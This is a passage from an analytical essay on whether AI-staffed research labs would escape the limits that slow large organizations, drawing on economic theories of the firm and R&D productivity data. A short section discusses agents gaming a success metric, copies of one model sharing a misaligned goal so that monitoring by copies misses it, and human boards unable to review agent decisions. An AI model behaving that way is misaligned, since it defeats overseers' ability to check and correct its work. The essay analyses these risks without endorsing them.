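These values of α are illustrations, but they indicate how strong the effect could be. Greenblatt and Lifland assume an exponent of 0.7 for research in labs of up to 4,000 people. For lost control alone to produce that exponent, each layer would have to lose 44% of what its superior wanted. Their exponent of 0.3 for larger labs would require a loss of 74% per layer. Most of the slowdown they expect must therefore come from something other than garbled instructions.

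Even a small loss at each layer of management can limit a firm's size, because wages grow at least as fast as the staff while output grows more slowly. Suppose a firm's output, after the cost of materials, would be worth twice its wages if nothing got lost. With a span of 7 and an α of 0.9, profit is highest with about six layers of management, or about 118,000 workers at the bottom. With an α of 0.99, the best number of layers is about 68, which would require more workers than could ever exist. Agents that lost 1% per layer instead of 10% would therefore practically remove this limit.

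Williamson's evidence for the loss came from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings along a chain. A drawing of an owl became a recognizable cat after 18 people each copied the previous person's version. Software can pass an instruction through any number of layers unchanged. If every agent can also consult the original, a misreading at one layer need not carry over to the next, and the losses no longer multiply.

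Reports going up are harder to preserve because managers have to shorten them. If seven subordinates each write one page and their manager passes on a single page, six layers turn about 118,000 pages into one. A better model would choose what goes on that page more wisely, but the rest would still be missing. Williamson therefore expected control to fall as a firm grows, even if everyone in it wanted the same thing. The person at the top has to give up detail about the old parts of the firm to follow the new ones.

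Economists disagree about whether such losses must limit a firm's size. Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz found that a hierarchy's height doesn't limit the firm's size if workers can't tell when someone is checking on them. Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller argued that errors grow only in proportion to the number of layers, and that good monitoring can correct them. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject both arguments and go further than Williamson. They simulated a superior and a perfectly obedient subordinate who exchange slightly distorted messages, and control collapsed within 100 rounds in eight of ten runs. They infer that every organization eventually becomes uncontrollable. But control never collapsed in an earlier version of the simulation, where the quality of an answer fell in proportion to the quality of the question. The result therefore depends heavily on their later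 assumption of a steeper fall.

### Managers' attention and knowledge

Lucas (1978), in *On the Size Distribution of Business Firms*, treats managerial talent as the scarce resource. A firm in this theory is one manager plus the labor and capital that this person supervises. In its simplest form, output is

*x* × *m*^*v*

where *x* is the manager's talent, *m* is the amount of labor and capital, and *v* is below 1 because the manager's attention is spread more thinly as *m* grows. If *v* is 0.85, a manager who supervises fifty times as much gets about 28 times the output. The most profitable size is proportional to (*x* / *w*)^(1 / (1 − *v*)), where *w* is the cost of a unit of labor and capital. A manager with 10% more talent should therefore run a firm that is 89% larger.

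A fall in *w* raises the best size of every firm by the same percentage. In a discussion of Lucas's work, the economist Garicano points out that growth in this model obeys Gibrat's law if and only if attention thins out according to a power function like the one above. A strict limit on what one manager can do is therefore compatible with company records in which large firms grow as fast as small ones.

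If a lab could copy its best manager, *x* would no longer be scarce. Fifty copies, each managing as much as the original, would produce fifty times the output. In Lucas's terms, though, the lab would be fifty separate firms, and the theory leaves out the work of coordinating them.

In 2000 Garicano proposed that hierarchies exist to economize on knowledge. Workers learn to solve common problems and pass the rare ones to experts, so that not everyone has to learn everything. If workers pass on a share *p* of their problems, and an expert spends *h* times as long on a question as a worker spends on a problem, one expert can serve

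1 / (*p* × *h*)

workers. With a *p* of 0.1 and an *h* of 0.2, that is 50 workers. If the workers are copies of the expert, *p* falls almost to zero for any problem that calls only for general knowledge, and this reason for having a hierarchy disappears. Agents would still pass problems on if they lacked information about the rest of the project. A lab might also run small, cheap models for routine work and have them refer hard problems to a large one, which would recreate Garicano's hierarchy to save compute.

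Cheap managers would also change the best shape of the hierarchy. *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* weighs managers' wages against the harm from slow decisions and concludes that spans at different levels become equal as wages cease to matter. Suppose a manager needs one unit of time for each subordinate. A decision that passes through every level of a firm with 200,000 workers then takes 156 units with a span of 50, 44 with a span of 7, and 33 with a span of 3. A lab with nearly free managers might therefore choose a span of about 3, which requires about 11 layers. But at an α of 0.9, they would preserve only 31% of the intent at the top, compared with 72% for a span of 50. Such a lab could decide quickly and keep control only if its agents passed on instructions almost perfectly.

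### The time needed to absorb newcomers

Edith Penrose argued in 1959 that managers limit how fast a firm can grow, but not how large it can eventually become. New managers learn how a firm works from experienced ones, who have less time for other work while they teach. *Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context* uses this argument to predict that a firm that grows fast in one period should slow down in the next. In company records, such a slowdown could look like an effect of size even though the earlier fast growth caused it.

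If experienced managers can absorb newcomers equal to a fraction *g* of their own number each year, the largest possible management team after *t* years is

*M*₀ × (1 + *g*)^*t*

where *M*₀ is the number at the start. The limit on percentage growth is the same for a small firm as for a large one. For software, Brooks's *Notes and References* cites an estimate by V. A. Vyssotsky of Bell Telephone Laboratories that a large project can sustain a staff increase of 30% a year. Faster growth strains the informal contacts that people rely on to get work done. At 30% a year, a fiftyfold expansion takes about 15 years.

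Edward Prescott and Michael Visscher offered a related theory in 1980, which QuantEcon's *Organization Capital* describes. A firm gathers knowledge about its employees, teams and production processes while it works, and it needs this knowledge to expand. Gathering it faster is costly, which limits growth. But a firm with twice the output also gathers about twice as much, so the growth rate it can sustain is independent of its size, as Gibrat's law requires.

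Copying agents weakens this limit on growth more than it weakens any other. Once a lab knows what one agent does well, it knows the same about every copy, and a new copy can start with an experienced agent's notes. The lab can then add agents as fast as it can add chips. Penrose's limit would still apply to the people who supervise the agents. Nobody can know in advance how well a group of agents will work together at a scale no lab has tried.

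### Conflicting incentives

Bengt Holmström argued in 1989 that conflicts of interest put large firms at a disadvantage in research. Most work in a large firm is routine and easy to measure, while research is risky, slow and hard to judge. If the firm pays generously for measurable results, its employees will neglect research. If it weakens these rewards and relies on rules instead, it protects the routine work but discourages people from trying anything unusual. A small research company faces less of this conflict because it has less routine work to protect.

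A standard model of pay illustrates the problem. The best share of a measured result to pay to the worker who produced it is

*b* = 1 / (1 + *r* × *k* × σ²)

where *r* is the worker's dislike of risk, *k* is how quickly extra effort becomes unpleasant, and σ² is the variance that luck adds to the measure. If *r* × *k* is 1, a routine job with a variance of 0.25 calls for a share of 80%, and a research job with a variance of 4 calls for only 20%. The researcher has much less reason to work hard, and closer supervision is a poor substitute when the supervisor can't tell a bad idea from bad luck.

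An AI agent has no salary to lose and doesn't get tired, so *r* and *k* don't have their ordinary meaning. A lab can average the results of thousands of copies that behave alike, which removes most of the luck from a measure. But averaging doesn't correct a measure that rewards the wrong thing. If a lab trains its agents to maximize the share of experiments that succeed, every copy may learn to choose easy experiments.

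### The boundary of the firm

Ronald Coase asked in 1937 why firms exist when people could buy and sell each piece of work on the market. His answer, restated in Williamson's *The Logic of Economic Organization* (1988), was that a firm does whatever it can organize more cheaply than the market can, and stops growing when one more transaction would cost as much inside the firm as outside.

Suppose a lab can buy a software test for $100. Running the first test in-house costs $40, and each further test costs 10 cents more than the last because the work becomes harder to organize. The lab will run 600 tests, until running another costs as much as buying one, and buy the rest. If AI halves the lab's internal costs, it will run 1,600. But AI could also make it cheaper to find suppliers, write contracts and check deliveries. If AI also halves the total cost of buying a test, the lab will still run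 only 600.

Cheaper coordination inside firms doesn't by itself imply larger firms. Coase's boundary between what a firm does itself and what it buys also has little direct bearing on the pace of research, because a lab may learn as much from tests it buys as from tests it runs itself.

### Demand and finance

A firm can be perfectly organized and still run out of customers. To sell more of the same product, it usually has to lower the price. If a 1% price cut raises the quantity sold by *e* percent, revenue is proportional to

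quantity^(1 − 1/*e*)

A firm that sells 50 times as much earns only about 7 times the revenue if *e* is 2, and about 23 times the revenue if *e* is 5. Copying workers changes the cost of production but not *e*. A lab could escape the limit for a time by inventing new products, so demand slows the growth of firms with one successful product more than that of firms with many.

Finance limits the rate of growth. A firm that relies on its own profits can grow each year by its return on capital times the share of profits it reinvests. If it earns 20% on its capital and reinvests everything, a fiftyfold expansion takes more than 21 years. Outside investors can shorten this, but they have to believe in the firm's prospects, which may be hard to judge.

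Finance could matter more in an automated lab than in an ordinary research company. The lab must buy or rent computing power for each additional agent before that agent earns anything, and without a shortage of skilled people to limit it, the lab may next run short of money. Demand affects the pace of research less. The lab uses many of its discoveries itself, for example to train its next model, and needs customers mainly because their payments and the hope of future payments fund the computing power.

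### The case for growth by copying

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI and history, has made the boldest argument that copying AI staff would remove what slows large organizations down. He worked it out with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, and in *What fully automated firms will look like* (Patel, 2025) he gives it a 25% chance of being roughly right. The argument concerns future AI systems that can do almost anything a person can do.

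Firms today have trouble hiring and training good people. An automated firm could copy its best engineer, including the judgment and unwritten knowledge that take a person decades to acquire. It could copy a team that already worked well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects. It could also copy its managers. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot personally oversee 200,000 employees, but copies of an AI chief executive could replace the company's 30,000 middle managers and check every change to its software. A central model would absorb what the copies had learned, through written summaries, shared internal representations or direct changes to its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

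In the terms of the theories above, Patel expects talent to stop being scarce (Lucas), α to come close to 1 (Williamson), newcomers to need no time to settle in (Penrose), and employees to have no interests of their own (Holmström). If all of this happened, all four causes of slowdown would disappear.

In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen notes that some companies stay much more efficient than others for decades, yet the best ones do not take over one industry after another. A population evolves only if its members vary, some do better than others, and the successful ones produce offspring that resemble them. Companies meet only the first two conditions. A new division may have none of its parent's strengths, because those strengths depended on particular people. *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* had made the same point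 earlier, arguing that much of a company's character comes from its senior officers, who cannot divide in two as bacteria do. An automated firm could avoid this problem by copying all of its staff.

Human companies already do some copying. Kellogg Insight's *When to slow your AI roll* (2025) summarizes work by the economist Sara Moreira on why a few consumer goods companies became much larger than their competitors. A key factor was standardization, meaning how far a company reuses components, knowledge and relationships across products and places. IKEA builds many kinds of furniture from similar parts. Starbucks opens shops efficiently because it reuses floor plans, menus and staff training.

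Moreira's work supports the claim that firms can grow larger if they can reuse what already works. It is weaker evidence about research, where Trammell argues that duplicates are almost worthless. Fifty copies of a successful research team would each need a different problem to work on.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, examine whether the center of a firm could use everything its parts know. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planning fails because useful knowledge is scattered among people on the spot, who often can't put it into words. AI weakens this argument by turning more local knowledge into data that a firm can store and copy, and by letting a single decision-maker process more information. Retailers were early examples of this trend. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a system at headquarters to direct when each shop mixed dough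 and handed out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers chose what each store would stock.

Their model has *N* local units, each with its own manager, and a headquarters that can process information about *K* of them. For those *K* units, central control multiplies the value of a manager's effort by *m*. Without headquarters, a manager would achieve a share *a* of what the two achieve together. Central control is better whenever

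*m* > (*N* / *K*) × [1 + *a*(*N* + 1) / (*N* − 1)]

This condition is sufficient but not necessary. With 100 units and an *a* of 0.5, meeting it requires coordination to multiply the value of effort by about 7.6 if headquarters can process 20 units, and by about 1.5 if it can process all 100. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore expect AI to produce larger firms with less freedom for local managers. Like most of the theories, theirs predicts firm size and where decisions are made, but not how fast such a firm would make discoveries.

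### Objections to the copying argument

A firm that can copy anything still has to know what is worth copying. Branwen compares companies to learning systems that have a fast inner process and a slow outer check. The inner process is a company's plans and internal targets, which can go badly wrong without anyone inside noticing. The outer check is profit and bankruptcy, which are reliable but provide very little information. Owners learn from a bankruptcy that something was wrong, but not which of the company's many decisions caused it.

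Patel accepts this objection and expects no single firm to absorb the whole economy, because a company that grows too large may lose touch with its market. Copying could make the problem worse, since a lab could spread a new method to 200,000 agents in an afternoon, long before sales or the next model's performance showed whether the method worked. Adding agents increases the number of decisions but doesn't speed up feedback from the outside world. The objection is weaker for research that can be tested quickly and reliably, such as making a program run faster, than for choosing which research to pursue.

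The second difficulty is conflict between the firm and its shareholders. Patel predicts that this conflict will intensify, even as conflicts between managers and employees vanish, because the AI staff will know everything about the firm while the shareholders will know "roughly nothing". The weakest link in Williamson's chain would then be the one between people and the first layer of agents. Suppose a human board can examine one important decision in 100 when a lab has 4,000 workers. If the lab grows to 200,000 agents and the board stays the same size, the board can examine one in 5,000, or one in 250,000 if the agents also decide fifty times as fast. Human review would slow the lab's growth only to the extent that people insist on understanding what they approve.

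Agents that share each other's goals may not share the firm's. Copies of one model will tend to have the same goals, which removes the rivalries between departments that trouble human firms. But if training has given the model a goal that differs from the firm's, every copy has it. A copy that checks another copy's work may then find nothing wrong with it, whereas a dishonest manager in a human firm works among colleagues with other interests, some of whom may object.

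Shared blind spots could do similar damage without any conflict of goals. In *Organizing Intelligence*, a survey of research from Google DeepMind, Gonzalez (2026) warns that a firm that commits to a single base model may lose diversity in its thinking. The older incentive conflicts would also continue while people remained in the organization. Gonzalez notes that employees who work with agents may still put their own unit's goals ahead of the firm's. A lab could create the same conflict among agents by giving each group a separate target to maximize.

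Finally, agents can share a file instantly, but each of them still has to read it. The OS/360 project ran into this problem when it gave every programmer a full copy of its documents. Within six months each copy was about five feet thick, and some 150 pages changed every day. Brooks recalls that keeping the copies up to date took a significant part of each workday. The project switched to microfiche, small sheets of film that made updating much easier. Brooks saw a drawback to the switch, because filing the paper pages by hand had at least ensured that people read the changes.

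If an automated lab produced changes at a similar rate, 150 pages per 1,000 workers per working day, 200,000 agents would produce 30,000 pages a day. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig estimate that a model in 2025 could take in at most a couple of thousand pages at once, so one day's changes would be about fifteen times that limit. Larger limits help, but the amount to read grows with the lab. In their formula, AI raises *K*, the number of units that headquarters can follow, while copying agents raises *N*. Central control becomes easier only if *K* grows faster than *N*.

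Agents can instead search the files and read only what concerns them. This works if an agent can recognize what is relevant, which Brooks's programmers failed to do. One of them slowed down a function without knowing that a colleague depended on it. The central model that Patel imagines would also have to choose between reading everything and reading selectively, but on a larger scale, since studying every conversation of every copy would take about as much compute as running the copies. Patel suggests that losing some information is useful, because having to express an idea in a few words forces the sender to work out what matters.

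Brynjolfsson and Hitzig likewise expect some decisions to stay local even if machines make every decision. Signals take time to travel, and no set of instructions can cover every situation, so agents on the spot may need the authority to act on their own. Researchers constantly face situations nobody foresaw. A lab that gives its agents this authority works faster, but it must find out afterwards what they did and whether their results fit together.

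## Research records: what firms get from more researchers

Economists have compared research spending with patents, new products and measured improvements in technology for more than half a century. These comparisons concern the pace of research, except that some company studies use a firm's own growth as a stand-in for what its research achieved. In many of the studies, output per researcher or per dollar falls. The fall comes partly from how organizations work, partly from the people in them, and partly from the problems they study. Those research problems would be the same for an AI agent.

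### Cost spreading

Large firms spend more on research than small ones in the same industry, but they get fewer patents and new products per dollar. In *A Reprise of Size and R&D*, Cohen and Klepper (1996) showed that this pattern can arise simply because large firms spread the cost of each discovery over more output. Many economists had taken the pattern to mean that size gives no advantage in research.

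Suppose two carmakers have the same list of five ideas for cheaper production. Testing an idea costs $1 million, and a success saves $20 per car. One firm will sell 100,000 cars and the other a million, so a success is worth $2 million to the small firm and $20 million to the large one.

| Chance of success | Expected gain, 100,000 cars | Expected gain, 1 million cars |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $1.8 million | $18 million |
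| 70% | $1.4 million | $14 million |
| 60% | $1.2 million | $12 million |
| 20% | $0.4 million | $4 million |
| 10% | $0.2 million | $2 million |

The small firm tests only the first three ideas, because the others would cost more than they are likely to save. It can expect 2.2 successes for $3 million, or 0.73 per million dollars. The large firm tests all five and can expect 2.5 successes for $5 million, or 0.5 per million dollars. Its average is about a third lower, but its last two tests cost $2 million and save an expected $6 million. Ten small firms would together spend $30 million to make about the same improvements to a million cars.

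In this example, the large firm's average falls because it can afford to try ideas that a small firm would reject, not because its staff are less able or worse organized. A lab with AI staff would do the same, probably to a greater extent. If agents cut the cost of a test to $100,000, even the small carmaker would try all five ideas. An AI developer that spends $10 billion a year on computing power gains $100 million from a 1% improvement in efficiency, so it should pursue many small improvements that a developer a tenth of its size would ignore. Output per agent could therefore drop sharply even in an automated lab with no coordination problems.

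Patent counts probably also exaggerate the gap between large and small firms. In *Firm Size and the Nature of Innovation within Industries*, also from 1996, Cohen and Klepper distinguish new products from better ways of making existing ones. A firm can't easily sell a process improvement on its own, and it seldom leads to much growth, so its value depends on how much the firm already produces. This gives large firms more reason to work on processes. Clancy and Dyèvre, in *Big firms have different incentives*, cite a 1994 survey of 1,500 manufacturing labs in which 35% of respondents considered patents effective for protecting products, but only 23% for protecting processes. So a large firm may make many improvements that never appear in patent records.

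Some studies find no decline with size. Henderson and Cockburn (1996) used internal data from drug companies and found that larger research efforts were more productive, partly because a company with varied projects could apply what it learned in one to another. In *Reconciling the Firm Size and Innovation Puzzle*, Anne Marie Knott and Carl Vieregger examined whether the usual decline was a measurement error. They estimated that a firm with 10% more revenue has 0.14% higher research productivity, according to *large firms actually are good innovation too* (2016), an article from ITIF, a US technology policy institute. At that rate, a firm ten times as large would be only about 3% more productive, which is hardly an advantage but does contradict the idea that research productivity falls sharply with size.

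*Firm Size and Innovative Performance* (Bachmann and Kataishi, 2025) is the broadest summary, combining 655 estimates from 95 studies published between 1993 and 2017. About 77% of the estimates are positive, meaning larger firms innovate more. The average partial correlation is 0.13, so size accounts for less than 2% of the variation in innovation that the studies' other variables leave unexplained. The link is stronger for research budgets and patents than for sales of new products, and weaker among firms that already innovate.

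This result provides little evidence about output per researcher, because most of the studies measure total innovation. A firm with ten times the researchers and twice the patents of a smaller one would count as evidence that size helps.

### What large firms choose to work on

*Growth through Heterogeneous Innovations* (2018), by Ufuk Akcigit and William Kerr, separates internal innovation, which improves a firm's existing products, from external innovation, which brings it into new product lines. Internal innovation grew somewhat faster with firm size than external innovation did. Akcigit and Kerr also matched US Census records with a government survey of research from 1979 to 1989, and found that firms with more employees spent a larger share of their research budget on processes.

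Cost spreading explains some of this, and so does what economists call the replacement effect. A company that invents a better product takes sales from its own old one, while a newcomer has no existing sales to lose. Clancy and Dyèvre suggest Google as an example, because a good chatbot threatened the advertising income from its search engine. They also describe a study of drug companies that bought smaller firms' research projects. The buyers were more likely to abandon a drug immediately if it overlapped with one they already sold.

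Akcigit and Nathan Goldschlag came closer to isolating the effect of the organization by comparing inventors who moved to large, old companies with similar inventors who moved to young ones. The two groups had patented at the same rate before moving. Afterwards, those at the large companies applied for 6% fewer patents and earned 13% more, which works out to about 17% fewer patents per dollar of pay.

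If the matching worked, the inventors' abilities can't explain this gap, so it must come from what the companies asked them to do or how well they supported the work. Clancy and Dyèvre favor the first explanation, that large companies steer inventors away from projects that would compete with existing products. Replacing the inventors with AI agents would not change this, because the incentive to protect existing products belongs to the company's owners. Better coordination would help only if poor support was the cause. The comparison also can't separate the effect of size from that of age, since the large companies were all more than 21 years old and the young ones were at most five.

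Large companies make major inventions as well as minor improvements. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, linked US patents to Census records of nearly all private employers. They classed a patent as a breakthrough if its text differed from earlier patents but resembled later ones, which suggests that other inventors followed it. In the 2010s, firms with more than 10,000 workers received about 48% of patents but about 70% of breakthroughs. Their share of breakthroughs had dropped to 59% in the 1990s, when smaller firms led much of the personal computer and internet boom. A few of those smaller firms later became very large.

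### When the same firm spends more

Comparing large firms with small ones mixes the effect of size with every other difference between them. Fort and colleagues avoided much of this problem by measuring how a firm's patenting changed when it raised its research spending. They adjusted for each firm's average level of patenting and for changes over time that affected all firms, such as new patent rules or a growing stock of public knowledge.

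The elasticity of patents to research spending was 0.26 in the late 1970s and 0.48 by the mid-2010s. A firm that doubled its spending could therefore expect about 20% more patents at the earlier elasticity and 39% more at the later one. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists estimates from earlier work of 0.12 to 0.34 for the United States, from three studies of patents, and 0.20 to 0.85 for groups of rich countries.

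This elasticity is a poor substitute for λ, the returns to parallel effort, even though the common knowledge stock stays roughly constant while one organization expands, which is useful for forecasting. It measures returns to spending, not labor, and a firm that doubles its research budget may pay higher salaries and hire fewer than twice as many people. Errors in the spending records also tend to pull the estimate towards zero. Other biases raise it. A firm is likely to spend more when it has promising ideas, so some of the extra patents would have come anyway. A patent that one firm wins may also be one that a rival has lost, in which case the return to the firm is larger than the return to the field.

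The rise from 0.26 to 0.48 is easier to interpret. Extra spending brought more additional patents as those four decades went on, whereas it should have brought fewer if growing research departments were becoming harder to run. However, the average firm in the sample also changed, as software and service companies replaced manufacturers.

### Output per researcher over time

The best-known evidence that research productivity is declining comes from studies of whole technologies. Bloom and colleagues found that it came to take 18 times as many researchers to keep computer chips improving at the same rate. Research productivity also fell by about 5% a year for seed yields, and at a similar rate for improvements in survival from cancer and heart disease. In the US economy as a whole, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth per unit of research effort has fallen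 by a factor of 41. Most of that fall comes from growth in the number of researchers, and slower productivity growth explains less than a factor of two.

Research productivity also declined in more than 85% of the stock-market-listed companies studied, by an average of about 10% a year, which halves it every seven years. These figures are weaker evidence about research because they compare a company's research spending with its own growth, for example in sales, and that growth also slows when the company's market matures.

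How much of the chip industry's decline came from crowding, and how much from harder ideas? The idea production function gives an answer for any assumed λ. Progress per researcher is the growth rate divided by *L*:

*L*^(λ − 1) × *A*^(−β)

The first factor is the loss from crowding, and the second is the loss from harder ideas. Density kept growing at a constant rate, so *A*^β must have risen by the same factor as *L*^λ. With 18 times as many researchers, crowding therefore cut progress per researcher by a factor of 18^(1 − λ), and harder ideas cut it by a factor of 18^λ.

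| λ | Fall due to crowding | Fall due to harder ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 18-fold |
| 0.7 | 2.4-fold | 7.6-fold |
| 0.5 | 4.2-fold | 4.2-fold |
| 0.3 | 7.6-fold | 2.4-fold |

The crowding column doesn't measure the organization's share, nor does the other column measure the problem's. The researchers worked for dozens of competing firms that kept secrets from one another, so some of the crowding must have been duplicated work that a single lab could avoid, whoever staffed it. Some was unavoidable because certain steps had to wait for the results of others.

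The second column also includes limits that are specific to people. Benjamin Jones found in 2009 that inventors were getting their first patents at older ages and working in larger teams, which suggests that they had to learn more to reach the frontier. An AI model also has to learn the material, but a lab can train it once and copy it. Ekerdt and Wu add that expanding research draws in people who are less suited to it, so average ability falls even if ideas are no harder to find. Copies of one model would all be equally able. The remaining limits come from the research problems themselves, such as the additional manufacturing steps that smaller transistors require, and AI staff would face these in full.

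### The dispute over harder ideas

Fort and colleagues dispute that there was a decline. They measure ideas by counting patents instead of inferring them from productivity growth. Across all US firms, patents per dollar of research spending, adjusted for consumer prices, rose to about 1.5 times their initial level between the late 1970s and the mid-2010s. Breakthroughs per dollar rose sharply in the middle of the period and then fell, but ended higher than they began. A firm's patent growth also predicted its growth in sales per worker about as well at the end of the period as at the start. The decline was in the growth that patents could not account for.

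Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* illustrates the argument with a hypothetical case in which researchers keep developing better seeds, but farmers don't buy them because they distrust new varieties or haven't heard of them. Crop yields would stagnate and research would look unproductive, even though the problem was in the market. The article cites evidence that less productive US firms have taken market share from more productive ones.

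The two sides may be less opposed than their titles suggest, because they count ideas differently. If each patent adds a fixed amount to the stock of knowledge, patents per researcher are proportional to

*L*^(λ − 1) × *A*^(1 − β)

Suppose that λ is 1, β is 0.2 and the stock doubles. Patents per researcher then rise by 74% while the growth rate per researcher falls by 13%, so both sides would be right about their own measure. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises productivity by a constant percentage, and they concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would be a more accurate title. If each patent raises productivity by a constant percentage, rising patents per dollar do contradict them.

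After accounting for each firm's research spending, Fort and colleagues found that average patenting declined steadily in only two of 18 comparisons. One of the two was the standard comparison of patents with research spending, and this result fits the older view. Their case against a general decline relies on other measures, such as citations and the payroll of research labs.

For an AI lab, the chip record is probably the better guide. A developer can use an algorithm as soon as it finds one, so the market's failure to adopt good ideas matters little, and forecasts concern percentage gains in efficiency, not numbers of patents. According to Erdil and colleagues, however, critics have objected that the chip record's results change when research effort is counted in other reasonable ways.

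Ideas also don't have to get steadily harder to find. Camuffo, Gambardella and Pignataro (2024), in *Search Speed and Theory Discovery*, followed listed US companies from 1981 to 2021 and found that patents per research dollar within the average firm fell at first and then recovered, with an estimated turning point around 2009. In their model, a firm gradually uses up the discoveries one approach can offer and starts afresh when it finds another. Faster search exhausts the old approach sooner, which gives the firm a stronger reason to look for a new one. By this reasoning, agents in an automated lab would first make ideas harder to find, and the lab's later pace would depend on how well the agents found new approaches.

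### Large and small teams

Research teams have grown along with research effort, and size may affect what a team discovers as well as how much. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans studied this in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), using more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They scored each work on whether later researchers treated it as a new starting point or as an addition to what came before:

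*D* = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*)

Here *a* is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, *b* is the number that cite both, and *c* is the number that cite only the references. If *a* is 60, *b* is 20 and *c* is 20, *D* is 0.4. *D* is 1 if no later work cites any of the references, with or without the paper. It is negative if every work that cites the paper also cites its references.

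Average disruption fell as teams grew, in all three kinds of work. Large teams built on more recent and popular work than small teams did, and their papers attracted attention sooner. Differences in topic explained only a small part of the pattern. Most of it remained when the same person worked in teams of different sizes, which suggests that the pattern comes mainly from the team rather than the topic or the individual.

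The measure has drawn serious criticism. Reference lists have become longer over the years, so more papers cite any given source, and *c* rises for reasons unrelated to originality. If *c* in the example grew from 20 to 120, *D* would fall from 0.4 to 0.2 although nothing about the paper had changed. Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli reanalyzed the relationship with this in mind and found that team size had a very small effect, and that beyond about eight authors larger teams were slightly more disruptive. The measure also wrongly gives a score of 1 to any paper whose references are missing from the database, because *b* and *c* are then zero.

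Even if the original finding holds, it concerns the kind of work a team does, and a less disruptive paper may be just as useful. The finding doesn't measure output per person, so it can't be used to estimate λ. Large teams might avoid unusual ideas because members have to agree on a plan, or because expensive projects need safe results to keep their funding. A lab could avoid the first problem by dividing its agents into thousands of small teams, but it would still face the second wherever agents had to compete for limited computing power.

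### Estimating λ and β separately

The chip record fixes only the ratio of λ to β, so splitting the industry's decline required an assumed λ. The more closely researchers and technology have grown together, the less their history reveals about each exponent. If the logarithms of *A* and *L* have a correlation of *r*, then *n* observations are worth only about

*n* × (1 − *r*²)

for estimating the two exponents separately. In the US productivity data of Bloom and colleagues, the correlation is 0.974, so 67 years of records are worth about three.

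When Erdil and colleagues fitted the equation to these data, they got a λ of 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82, and a β of 5.4 with a standard error of 2.5. They estimated the ratio λ/β, about 0.25, much more precisely, as long as λ was above zero. But they could not rule out a λ of zero, probably because their input measure, spending on research, software and entertainment, does not closely track the work that raises productivity.

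Studies that count patents across countries also leave β uncertain. The studies reviewed in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* estimated how new patents respond to the existing stock, and their exponents range from 0.02 to 1.44. This exponent equals 1 − β, so β ranges from 0.98, where past discoveries severely slow progress, to −0.44, where they speed it up.

Stockfish, an open-source chess program, offers one better case. Volunteers have improved it for more than a decade, and each change must perform well enough in thousands of test games to be accepted. Erdil and colleagues measured the program's efficiency by how much less computing time it needed to play equally well, and used the number of tests completed per day as the research input. The number of tests rose and fell while the program steadily improved, so the two were much less correlated than in the national data. They estimated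 a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48, with standard errors below 0.08. Doubling the number of tests per day would make progress about 31% faster, and each doubling of efficiency would slow it by about 28%.

For Stockfish, the full estimate of the ratio of λ to β is 0.82. Dividing annual growth in efficiency (55%) by annual growth in tests (23%) gives a misleading 2.4, because this shortcut works only when both series have grown steadily for a long time, and these had not.

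For each of four other fields of software, Erdil and colleagues had a single long-run growth rate and a count of the people who had published on the subject. They had to start with a broad guess about λ, with a median of 1 and a 90% range from 0.08 to 12.7, and see how far the data narrowed it.

| Field | λ, median and 90% range | Ratio of λ to β, median and 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 (0.3 to 6.0) | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
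| Learning by trial and error (reinforcement learning) | 1.5 (0.3 to 6.7) | 1.6 (0.5 to 3.7) |
| Solvers for logic problems | 2.1 (0.4 to 11.3) | 3.5 (1.3 to 6.9) |
| Linear programming | 1.3 (0.2 to 5.8) | 1.1 (0.2 to 3.1) |

The ranges for λ are too wide to be useful. At some values in them, doubling the number of researchers would barely affect progress, and at others it would speed up progress more than 50-fold. The ranges for the ratios are narrower.

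Of these software cases, only the chess program Stockfish therefore has a usable λ, and its input is tests rather than people. A test needs both an idea and the computing time to try it, so the estimate combines research labor with experiment compute. Causation may also run the other way, because volunteers may run more tests when the program is improving quickly. Stockfish also has an easy and reliable way to tell whether a change is an improvement, which most of an AI lab's research lacks.

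## Experiments on human teams of different sizes

Records of firms and inventors can't show how the same people would have done in a team of a different size. *The Influence of Individual and Team Cognitive Ability* reports that nuclear power plant operators performed worse in larger teams, but the link was no longer statistically significant after controlling for each team's average mental ability. The researchers suggest that leaders of struggling teams ask for more staff, in which case poor performance would make teams larger rather than the reverse.

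Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning people to teams at random and giving every team the same task, so ability and difficulty don't vary systematically with team size. These experiments measure output per worker and have no bearing on how fast firms grow. They come closer than historical records to measuring λ, the returns to parallel effort, but few of the tasks resemble research.

### Lost effort and lost coordination

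In the 1880s Maximilien Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer, measured how hard men could pull alone and in groups. *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (Latane, Williams and Harkins, 1979) repeats his figures from a German summary. One man pulled with an average force of 63 kilograms, three men with 160 and eight men with 248. The men in the group of eight therefore averaged 49% of the force of a man pulling alone. Psychologists call this fall in output per person the Ringelmann effect.

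The psychologist Ivan Steiner noticed that the total loss was proportional to the number of pairs in the group, as if everyone had to coordinate with everyone else. The group lost about 15% of one man's strength per pair. If this pattern continued, a group of 15 would pull with no force. Kravitz and Martin, who located Ringelmann's original article, report in *Ringelmann rediscovered* (1986) that he also attributed the loss to poor coordination, though he knew that motivation could matter.

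Ingham, Levinger and colleagues (1974), in *The Ringelmann Effect*, repeated the test with 17 groups of six students. They built a frame with footrests and a taut rope so nobody slipped or pulled at the wrong angle. Students pulled at 91% of their solo strength in pairs, 82% in threes and 78% in sixes. The decline after three was not statistically significant.

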